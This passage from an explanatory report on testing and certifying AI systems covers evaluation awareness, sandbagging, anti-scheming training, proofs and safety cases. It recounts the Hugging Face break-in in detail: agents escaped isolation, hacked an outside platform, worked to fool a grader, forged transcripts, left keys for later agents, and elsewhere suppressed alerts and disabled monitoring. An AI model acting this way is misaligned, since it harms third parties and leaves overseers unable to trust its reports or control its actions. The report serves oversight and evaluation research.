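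The effect on RAND's scale could still be large. The scale gives an amateur operation a budget of $1,000, enough for five runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. If amateurs could get such a model without safeguards, a network built to level 1 or 2 would no longer stop the people those levels were meant to stop. Its security measures would have to become stricter for it to stay at the same level. A security rating should therefore include its date, as a jailbreak test result should, because a network rated level 3 in 2024 may no longer meet that level in 2027.

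### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models, and they have the advantage of seeing their own code and settings without anyone trying to stop them. In 2026 AISI used frontier models to look for mistakes in the cloud settings of its own research platform. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reports similar success with internet-connected devices, including software in critical infrastructure.

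An agency could use a Zero Energy run to test a copy of its network every month. At $168 a run, it would spend about $2,000 a year on model use, far less than it would pay a team of human testers. These tests would expose errors like the router mistake.

The agency must also repair the flaws it finds. If the search finds 200 flaws a month and staff can safely test and install only 50 repairs, the backlog grows by 150 a month, and an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. AI can write many of the repairs too, but someone still has to check that a repair does not stop pension payments, and some older devices cannot accept updates. Defenders probably gain most where one company can repair a product for everybody, as with a phone or a cloud service, and less at a benefits agency with a twenty-year-old records system.

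### When the encryption itself weakens

Nearly every protection described so far depends on cryptography, including the signature on a model update and the connection between a citizen and the agency. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so fixing the software that uses it will not remove them. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods and have restricted access to the findings.

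NIST's post-quantum standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses. The US government has called for a faster move to them. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

The agency cannot tell from the statement which of its systems are affected, but it can list where it uses the older methods. Records that stay sensitive for decades should come first, because an attacker can copy encrypted medical notes today and read them once a practical attack exists. Buying the level 5 draft's two encryption devices from different suppliers protects against a fault in one product, but both could fail together if they use the same weakened mathematics.

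### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, after which, according to RAND, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies. The developer then cannot ban an account, add a filter or recall the model. The US government was able to force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 because they ran on computers the company controlled, but no order to Z.ai would remove GLM-5.2 from the computers of people who have already downloaded it. A leak has the same effect, and RAND counted at least one case by 2024 in which a leading model's weights leaked irreversibly.

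Anyone with the weights can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. One alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. AISI found in October 2026 that this worked well for open models of proteins, but that further training might undo it.

The UK AI Security Institute found that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the shorter gap held, an open model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. The institute cautions that open models may not match the latest jumps in ability as quickly. If they do, it will matter less that Zero Energy's attackers had their safeguards switched off, because anyone will be able to switch off an open model's safeguards.

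Governments can still regulate what people do with an open model. A federal agency that builds its benefits assistant on one needs the same authorisation to operate and must follow the same practices for high-impact AI. In the EU, the assistant would still count as high-risk. Laws against fraud and hacking apply whichever model a criminal uses, but they do little to stop criminals the police cannot find or reach.

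An open model even has some advantages for the agency. The agency can keep the exact version it tested for as long as it likes, run it on an isolated network and let testers examine the model's internal activity. It still has to guard its copy against tampering, and if someone discovers a hidden trigger, the agency may have to work out the fix itself.

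## Testing models that can tell they are being tested

Every product test assumes that the product will behave in use as it did in the test. This is a safe assumption for a kettle, which cannot detect that it is being tested. It was false for Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised the fixed routine of an emissions test and turned up the pollution controls until the test ended. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

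Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a capable AI model could come to behave differently in tests than in use without anyone intending it. Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

### How the gap can arise without cheating

Training adjusts a model until its answers score well, so a flaw in the scoring can shape how the model behaves. Suppose the benefits assistant's developer trains it on two kinds of claim. For claims with an answer key, the grader takes off marks for every missed detail. For the rest, the grader can check only how fast the assistant finished. If the claims with an answer key are formatted more tidily, the assistant may learn to read every page of a tidy claim and skim the others. The agency's test letters would probably be tidy too, so the assistant could read them carefully and still skim untidy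 claims in real use.

A model that detects a test may change behavior it can control, such as how thoroughly it works or whether it breaks a rule to finish a job. It might also hide some of its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In the classified US cyber test, for example, a model that sandbagged could stay below the threshold for a covered frontier model. Detecting a test does not affect errors the model cannot control, such as confusing two claimants called Maria Lopez.

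### Three ways to measure awareness

The simplest method is to show a model transcripts and ask which come from tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues did this with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, including public benchmarks, real conversations and records of agents at work. They measured the chance that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models of the time, scored 0.83, and a group of humans scored 0.92. Both Gemini and the humans found agents' work easier to classify than chats.

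That study shows what models can do when asked, but a model working on a task may never consider whether it is being tested. Researchers therefore also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned it might be in a test in about 13 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit. The true share could be higher, since a model may suspect a test without writing that down. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, outside testers at Apollo Research saw so many such remarks that they gave no formal verdict on the model's alignment. They did not expect to learn much without a lot of further work.

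Agents can also investigate their surroundings. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put one in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment for tests. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

The third method changes the model's internal activity. Researchers record that activity on material that looks like a test and on material that looks like real use, and calculate the average difference. They then subtract that difference while the model works and check whether its behaviour changes.

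Hua, Qin and colleagues tried this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025). They had trained a model to add a certain kind of note to its code more often in tests than in real use, so they knew its real behaviour. When they suppressed the pattern, the model wrote code as it did in real use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test.

### Whether awareness changes conduct

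A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would outside one, just as a careful driver drives the same way with or without an examiner in the car. Some test scenarios are also so artificial that any model with good reading comprehension would notice.

But awareness of being tested has changed how some models behave. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. The researchers then altered the model's written reasoning so that it treated the situation as either a test or real. It acted covertly less often when it treated the situation as a test, so part of the improvement may disappear in real use. Similarly, when Anthropic's researchers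 suppressed the internal patterns linked to awareness in Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more in some tests.

An agency can look for the same effect in its own system by running each case twice. Suppose it gives the benefits assistant 10,000 difficult claims with obvious signs of a test, then the same claims without those signs. If the assistant skips a required check 10 times in the first run and 50 times in the second, the difference is far too large to be chance, and the agency should disregard the first result. If the counts are 10 and 12, the assistant may well have detected the test, but there is no sign that this changed its behavior. The vendor can add a run with the internal pattern suppressed. For comparison, it should also suppress a random pattern of the same strength, because any interference can make a model work worse.

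### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent has to use one particular weakness to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", hidden data that proves it got in. There are 198 tasks that no model OpenAI tested has ever solved, and some are probably impossible. OpenAI had turned off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

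| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving each other notes in an internal store of software packages |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the store. An alert leads staff to the activity, but they let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | The agents' traffic crashes the store. OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board in the store and reach the internet |
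| 10–13 July | Agents find exposed passwords, enter Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in |
| 19 July | Agents take over part of OpenAI's research computers and set off an alert |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and tells the public |

According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem in early July, but the agents rebuilt their message board using a completely different method.

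The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 percent of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

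Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these flags for a perfect score, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that another grader would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI was not using such a grader, but the agents spent days working on ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, partly to find out how the grader worked. They ran commands on Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories.

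OpenAI's report says the agents wanted to find solutions to the tasks, while METR puts more weight on their interest in the grader. Of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack, 97 mentioned learning about the grader or getting access to it, and 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' records. About 60 percent seemed to be mainly after the grader and 30 percent mainly after the solutions or records. An AI model sorted the agents this way, and METR had no time to check the results carefully. Still, METR's explanation better fits the fact that the agents already had a way to calculate the flags.

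Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to take part. METR found a few that considered alerting a human but none that tried to. The agents also left tools behind for later agents. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running on a different internal model in a separate test found keys that earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator rights.

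### What the incident means for test results

The agents knew they were being tested, but this did not make them behave better. They directed their effort at the grader instead of the task. If they had submitted the flags they calculated, OpenAI would have recorded a perfect score for a skill they had not shown. Similarly, if a benefits assistant's grader checks only that each case is marked "complete", the assistant could get a perfect score by marking every case complete without doing the work. OpenAI's agents were also supposed to work separately but did not, so anyone who counted their runs as independent trials would have overestimated the strength of the evidence.

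The records of the test were not fully reliable either. Some agents learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found this in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the examples were small, obvious trials of the technique, but a more skilful forgery would be harder to find. OpenAI says none of the tampering it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, since OpenAI supplied the transcripts in which METR saw the false output.

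OpenAI also points out that customers do not get the system it tested. In early experiments after the incident, its production instructions and software made a model over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. This is reassuring for customers, but it also means that a model's result in one set-up is weak evidence of how it will behave in another. The experiments do not show whether awareness of being tested made the difference, because the production instructions also tell the model to stay within bounds.

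### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that the company misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He calls this a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community, and asks a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

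Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's timeline gives that argument some support, because in June staff had traced the earlier activity to the same test and let the test continue. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. If the court agrees with Bonta, developers will have a strong financial reason to stop a test at the first sign of trouble.

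### Remedies and their limits

On 12 October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the practices it thinks developers most urgently need. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes it as guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate models. The July incident began in such a gap, because the agents had learned to leave each other notes during training, two months before the test. The institute cannot make companies follow the guidance.

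The most direct remedy is a test that a model cannot distinguish from real work. The benefits agency could mix 100 invented claims a day into its 100,000 real ones, with the same kinds of formatting, spelling mistakes and bad photographs. It could then ask the model to pick out the invented claims. If the model does no better than guessing, awareness of being tested is unlikely to explain a good test result. The agency would have to repeat this check with each new model, because a more capable one may detect signs that the last one did not.

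Monitoring in real use avoids the problem of making tests realistic, because the cases are real. Suppose the assistant misdirected one record per 100,000 cases in testing, and the agency handles about 100,000 cases a day. The agency should then expect about one misdirected record a day. If a separate program counts ten in a day, the agency would quickly know that the test result no longer holds, because the chance of seeing that many at the tested rate is about one in nine million. But by then ten people's records would have gone to strangers, and the program counts only the failures it can recognise.

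The assistant must also be unable to tamper with the monitor. Boone reports that California's complaint cites an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Using a monitor similar to the model it reviews adds another weakness. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive.

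Researchers can examine a model's internals to check whether a good test result depends on awareness of being tested, but the method is still unreliable. They suppress an internal pattern linked to that awareness and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The pattern may capture only part of what the model uses to recognise a test, so unchanged behaviour does not prove that awareness had no effect on the result. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is also hard to detect. In a 2025 exercise run by the UK institute, one team trained some models to underperform and another tried to identify them. The second team tried ten methods, including some that examined internals, and could not reliably tell these models from the others.

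Outside investigators have less reason to overlook bad news, but they depend on the company for access. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates and questions they could cover, and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not query the main model involved. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report notes. It also acknowledges that wanting companies to stay willing to invite outsiders influenced some drafting decisions.

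Some readers on the forum LessWrong argued that reports like *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* should not be called independent. One asked for the kind of access American air-crash investigators have. METR wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the causes of the worst, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

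Outside testers can also lose control of a test. In 2026 the UK institute disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, registered accounts with outside companies and used a password that another lab's agent had left in public. The institute thinks its instructions may have contributed, because they did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. Internet access makes a test more realistic, but it also lets a misbehaving agent cause harm outside the test.

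## Using proofs and safety cases as grounds for approval

Tests of the benefits assistant cover only the cases that testers tried, and attackers and models may behave differently afterwards. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, but only for a claim that someone can state exactly. For other claims, an official has to rely on a safety case, which is a written argument that combines proofs, test results and judgment.

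### Proving one fact about the email tool

Suppose the agency wants to prove that the assistant's email tool can never send a claimant's record to an address that is not on that claimant's file. It needs three things:

1. A specification states exactly what must be true. Here, for every record r and address a, if the tool sends r to a, then a is on the approved list for r's owner.
2. A model of the world sets out the assumptions. Here, the assistant has no other way to send anything, the mail server delivers to the address it receives, and only clerks can change the lists.
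3. A verifier is a program that checks every step of the proof.

The tool looks up the approved list for the record, sends the email if the address is on it, and otherwise refuses. Sending an email to an approved address meets the specification, and a refusal cannot break it because nothing is sent. This holds for any single request, and therefore for any number of requests in any order. The proof makes no assumptions about the language model, so it still holds if a hidden instruction has taken the model over.

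In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) used a verifier to prove that PocketFlow, a small piece of software for building AI agents, would read files only in one folder, use only approved tools and stop after a set number of steps. The proof assumes that the AI might request any action the software accepts.

The guarantee holds only if every effect passes through the verified software. If the agency also let the assistant run any command, the proof about the email tool would no longer guarantee anything. The proof does not cover operating system bugs or hardware faults, so Moon and Varshney recommend combining it with other forms of isolation. The proof also does not cover what the assistant writes in an email.

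Other researchers have applied the method to approvals. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes software that intercepts each action the model requests and checks the facts against the organisation's own records, so a letter claiming that the customer has already approved a payment has no effect. *Agenra* (2026) describes a similar system that checks whether an approval exists, but not whether the reviewer judged correctly, so it would accept approvals from a clerk who approves everything.

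A proof about an agent system does not rule out every successful attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents an agent system with proved rules on where data may flow. Its design is similar to CaMeL, which separates instructions from data. The system was attacked in 1,296 runs, and the attack succeeded in two.

### Programs that no checker can clear

In a CaMeL-style design, the model writes a new program for each request, so the agency might want an automatic checker that approves every safe program and rejects every unsafe one. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proved that no such checker can exist.

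One of the paper's examples is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. For the assistant, the forbidden act might be emailing every record to a stranger. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, is true. A checker could run the program for a million steps, see nothing wrong and still not know whether it is safe. Watching a program will eventually catch any forbidden act, but for some safe programs it will never confirm that they are safe. If the rule is that the output must not depend on a secret, no method can confirm every breach or every case of compliance.

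If a program has a time limit, a checker can answer every question about it, but for some programs the checker has to run for about as long as the limit.

The theorem is less of an obstacle for the agency than it may seem. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty comes from specially built programs, not typical ones. The agency also does not need to determine whether every program is safe. It can accept only programs built from, say, ten approved steps with no open-ended loops, and send every other request to a clerk. The checker would reject some harmless programs, which would give clerks more work but would not expose anyone's records.

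### What people have proved so far

The best-known proof about ordinary software is for seL4, a kernel, the core part of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. In 2009, a team in Australia proved that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code met its specification. Writing the kernel took about two person-years, while the proof took about 20 and was about 200,000 lines long. At the same rate, proving that a 300-line email tool met its specification would take one person about eight months.

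In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, Ammann reports that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Ammann adds that the effort needed to verify software has grown quickly with its size.

For neural networks, researchers usually prove the narrower claim that small changes to an input cannot change the answer. One method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose an artificial neuron calculates 2x − y, where x may lie between 0.9 and 1.1 and y between 0.4 and 0.6. Its output must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. The verifier repeats this for every neuron. If the lowest possible score for the right answer is above the highest possible score for any other, this proves that the network answers correctly for every input in the range.

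The ranges become too wide in large networks. If two neurons both output x and a third subtracts one from the other, the true result is always zero, but simple range arithmetic treats the two outputs as unrelated and gives −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, this error can make the final range useless. Exact methods avoid the error but can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

In 2017, researchers proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. Later verification competitions included an image network with about 138 million weights, where the task was to verify its behavior under very small changes to a picture. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, says that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for verifiers to handle usefully.

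Larger verifiers would not solve the whole problem for the benefits assistant, because changing one word can change the correct answer. A slightly brighter photograph of a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian, but the assistant has to treat a pension of "1,200 a year" differently from one of "1,200 a month". A proof that its answer never changes when a single word does would therefore show that it misreads pensions.

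### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the same three parts for whole AI systems. This would produce either a proof that the system meets its specification or a reliable upper limit on the chance that it does not. The paper ranks possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide.

| Part | Lowest level | Highest level | For the email tool |
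|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | None needed, because the claim holds in every possible world | A short written list of assumptions |
| Specification | None | Everything people might want, in every context | One hand-written rule |
| Verifier | No numerical guarantee | A proof short enough for people to read and check | A proof of two cases |

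They compare AI testing with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. They do not think tests alone can give similar confidence in a powerful AI system, because the tests may miss a serious fault or the model may recognise that it is being tested.

Their own example of a difficult specification is a chatbot that never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on the person receiving it. If the chatbot tells a widow to wait three months before claiming her pension, she might get a larger one, or she might lose her home because she can't pay the rent. A complete specification would need a definition of harm and a model of her finances. The agency could use a substitute, such as the number of complaints, but a system built to minimise complaints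 might make it hard to complain.

Structural engineers also rely on models, but *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that guaranteed safe AI goes far beyond their methods by adding a formal specification of safety. An engineer can calculate the load on a beam without defining everything that might harm the people crossing the bridge. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) says that developers can specify narrow targets, such as a list of approved actions, but that checking broader properties quickly becomes too hard for computers.

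Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty. Second, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. Third, an AI that could reliably carry out dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible.

The last reply is the weakest, because a guarantee has to cover every way of causing harm and an attacker needs to predict only one. Admitting uncertainty is honest, but it quickly weakens the guarantee. In their example, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If the agency's model were wrong once in a million cases, the guaranteed probability of safety would be 90 percent for a day but only 5 percent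 for a month.

### Where the research has gone since 2024

Dalrymple launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), to put these ideas into practice. The original plan was to run AI in areas such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees, and to persuade governments that powerful AI should operate only behind "gatekeepers" that provide such guarantees.

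The programme has since narrowed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving so fast that it no longer made sense to fund a specialised one. The programme moved £18 million from that work to proof tools. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme also cancelled a planned call for projects on physical systems and now concentrates on cybersecurity. Ammann, who took over as director, considers early international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

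Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and air traffic control now use. This would be valuable, and people know how to specify it. But a firewall is conventional software, so verifying one would not show that anyone can specify what counts as harm to a widow.

### Guarantees from control theory

A different approach is to measure a language model's behaviour as it runs and correct it, as engineers do with aircraft. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) brings together existing work of this kind, which offers several types of guarantee.

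One guarantee depends on the model's "skip connections", which carry information past each layer. If they are strong enough, the internal representations of different words do not all collapse into the same one. This guarantee is about whether the network works properly, not whether it is safe.

Another technique estimates a feature such as negativity from the activity in a layer of the model, then changes that activity as little as possible to bring the estimate into an allowed range. This guarantees that the estimate at that layer is within the range, but the text may still be negative if the estimate is poor.

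The most useful result for certification is a method for estimating which outputs a user can get from a model. Testers divide the possible outputs into groups, hold many conversations and record which groups appear. With 20 groups, about 600 conversations are enough to be 95 percent confident of seeing every group that appears at least 1 percent of the time. In a test of how formal replies could be, repeated corrections over five turns reliably steered the small model Gemma3-4B to only about half the possible range.

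A group of outputs that never appears in testing may still be possible. At the benefits agency, an output with a probability just under the 1 percent limit could occur in almost 1,000 cases a day. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would require about 600,000 test conversations.

Amo Alonso and Pavone suggest that regulators could adopt such certificates, and write that the certificates hold "independent of any particular prompt distribution". This is hard to reconcile with the method, which draws its starting prompts from a chosen distribution. They acknowledge that current guarantees cover single features or parts of a model and have not yet been extended to a whole system.

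### When AI writes the proofs

AI systems can now write very large machine-checked proofs, which removes much of the human effort that held formal verification back. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof or read every line of it. The checker itself can be a few hundred lines of code that people have examined carefully.

Moon and Varshney had Claude models write both the specification and the proof for PocketFlow. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, which would cost $16 to $34 at a hypothetical price of $10 per million. PocketFlow is tiny and the result is not comparable to seL4, but an agency that could not spare a programmer for eight months could afford such a run.

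The specification is still difficult to get right, as their experiment showed. To catch empty specifications, they required the proof to fail when they removed its contents and when they planted an error. In one set-up, the template they gave the AI had no suitable field for the action that mattered, and an AI that could see the program's code left the nearest field blank. The safety rule was then true only because it applied to an empty list, but the specification still passed every check.

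The same could happen with a rule that every email in the assistant's log went to an approved address. If the tool never writes to the log, the rule is true and a verifier will confirm it, whatever the tool sends. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each rule applies to something that can happen.

A specification can also be meaningful but incomplete. Suppose a fraudster uploads a false change-of-address letter and the assistant updates the file. The assistant then emails the claimant's notes to the fraudster, whose address is now on the approved list. The proof about the email tool is still correct, but its assumption that only clerks can change the list is false. Ammann argues more generally that as proofs become cheaper, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit. The agency should therefore use the money it saves on proofs to pay for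 auditors who know how benefits fraud works.

### A safety case for the assistant

The agency will never have proofs for most of what it needs to know. A safety case shows how the available evidence supports a decision and where that evidence falls short. To make one, the operator states a claim about a system in a particular use, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

For the benefits assistant, the main claim might be that, until the next model update, it will misdirect fewer than one record per 100,000 typed claims in English or Spanish, and that no single letter can make it expose another person's file. A short version of the case could look like this (the evidence is invented):

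| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are rare in ordinary cases | 300,000 test cases with no misdirected record | Real letters will resemble the test letters | The agency introduces a new form in April |
| A fooled model cannot email a stranger | Proof about the email tool | Only clerks can change the approved addresses | The assistant may process address changes |
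| A fooled model cannot open another person's file | The access software refused every forbidden request from a hostile test program | The live system uses the same rules | Some couples share a file |
| Staff will notice if errors rise | A monitor caught 100 planted errors | New errors will resemble the planted ones | It may miss a mix-up between two people with the same name |

The column of doubts is the most useful one for the official deciding on approval. For example, if a couple with a shared file separates, a letter from one partner could lead the assistant to reveal the other's medical notes, even though all the evidence in that row is correct. The agency could split such files, send those cases to clerks or accept the risk in writing. If it does none of these, the official has a specific reason to refuse approval.

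The layout also makes weak links harder to hide. If the main claim needs all four smaller claims and each has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20 percent. An official who reads four separate reports, each with 95 percent confidence, could easily miss the combined risk.

### Four arguments for frontier models

In 2024, Clymer and other researchers set out four arguments a developer could use in a safety case for an advanced AI system. Several have since become harder to make.

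The simplest argument for safety is inability: the model could not cause the harm even if someone wanted it to. This argument no longer works for hacking by the leading models, since GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened network in every run of the UK institute's test. For other dangers, the argument depends on the model showing its full ability in tests. It remains useful for complete systems, because a benefits assistant with no payment tool cannot make a payment, however capable its model is.

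If a model is capable of harm, the developer can argue that safeguards will prevent that harm. This is now the main argument for releasing the most capable models. It is strong where ordinary software blocks an action, as with the email tool, but weaker where the safeguards have to recognise a dangerous conversation, because expert testers keep finding jailbreaks. The break-in at Hugging Face also showed that a test environment may not be isolated even when its operators think it is.

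A model is trustworthy if it could cause harm but reliably avoids doing so. The evidence for this comes mainly from the model's behaviour, and it is weaker if the model can recognise when it is being tested. A good record in monitored, low-stakes work can help show that a model is trustworthy for similar work, but in 2026 it is not enough by itself for a model with access to critical systems.

The last argument, deference, relies on the judgment of trusted AI advisers. Someone must first show that the adviser is trustworthy, which is the problem the developer was trying to solve. METR's experience with an AI reviewer that adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was checking suggests that current models are not ready for this role. A machine-checked proof avoids this problem because readers can rely on the checker instead of the AI.

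### What safety engineers object to

Researchers at the University of York, a centre for safety engineering, criticised this approach in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026). They argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but little of the method.

They mainly object that most AI safety cases begin when the model is finished. The developer tests it, finds nothing bad enough to prevent release, and argues that it is safe. They point out that in aviation, an engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument. They also object that some AI safety cases count only disasters with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. In one published example, a claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting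 the two.

A safety case can also become a formality, which engineers call "paper safety". In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe after so many years of flying. An agency that has already announced a launch date for its assistant would also be tempted to treat the safety case as a formality.

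Feakins and colleagues recommend starting from hazards, meaning possible sources of harm, and keeping the case up to date until the system is retired. For the benefits assistant, the steps would be:

1. The agency lists the hazards, such as a model that reads strangers' letters and can also send email.
2. It removes a hazard if it can, for example by having clerks send all messages.
3. If it cannot, it reduces the likelihood or severity of harm, for example with an address filter.
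4. It records the remaining risk, and a named person either accepts it or pays for more protection.
5. It tracks the hazards in a log and revises the case when the system or the evidence changes.

This is good advice, and following it would have brought up the email tool before anyone built it. It is harder to follow for the model itself, because the agency buys the model already trained and must rely on the developer for evidence about its training. The York researchers' own example safety case is also only a basic outline.

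One of their examples shows how easily a safety case can understate the remaining risk. They suggest that a developer might accept the few covert actions that remained after OpenAI and Apollo Research trained a model not to take them. Since that model behaved better when it thought it was being tested, the developer would be accepting a risk of unknown size.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

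A well-organised argument is of little use if nobody outside the company can examine the evidence. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the AI claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to check. Researchers who report a result on a standard image test usually publish their code and data, but a company that reports that its model gives no significant help with biological weapons rarely publishes its test procedure or explains how it chose the threshold for "significant".

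In their example, a model refuses 94 percent of harmful prompts. To check that figure, an outsider needs the prompts, the scoring rules, the judging method and the exact version of the model. If 80 percent of the prompts were blunt requests that the model always refused, and the rest were disguised, the model would have answered 30 percent of the disguised ones. A buyer could not know this without the list of prompts.

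Even relatively open companies publish incomplete safety evidence. Anthropic released a technical report and a risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and outside bodies tested the model. But Vishwarupe and colleagues note that the company redacted important parts of the risk assessment and that outsiders could not reproduce the main safety claims.

Publishing everything would be dangerous, since a test for help with biological weapons could itself help someone make one. They therefore propose three levels of disclosure for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference:

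1. If publication is safe, the authors release everything needed to repeat the test.
2. If it is not, they show the material to approved reviewers in confidence and publish a summary.
3. If even that is too dangerous, they explain why and weaken the claim. The result can serve as background, but not as proof that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

A conference can enforce this rule only for the papers it receives, and companies publish many of their safety claims themselves. Confidential review also needs experts who are qualified, independent and willing to keep secrets. But a government buyer can adopt the same rule. The benefits agency could require its vendor to let an assessor repeat every test that the safety case depends on, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. If the vendor refuses, the agency should remove that evidence from the case and decide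 whether the remaining evidence still supports the main claim.

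## Independent certification and keeping a certificate valid

An assessor who repeats a vendor's tests helps the benefits agency only if the agency has good reason to trust the assessor. In older industries, an accreditation body checks the assessors, and a regulator can step in when a product turns out to be unsafe. For AI, parts of this oversight do not exist yet, and a certificate can go out of date within weeks.

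### Who checks the checkers

| Link in the chain | Job | For an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | For the assistant's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the system and supplies evidence | The vendor | The vendor |
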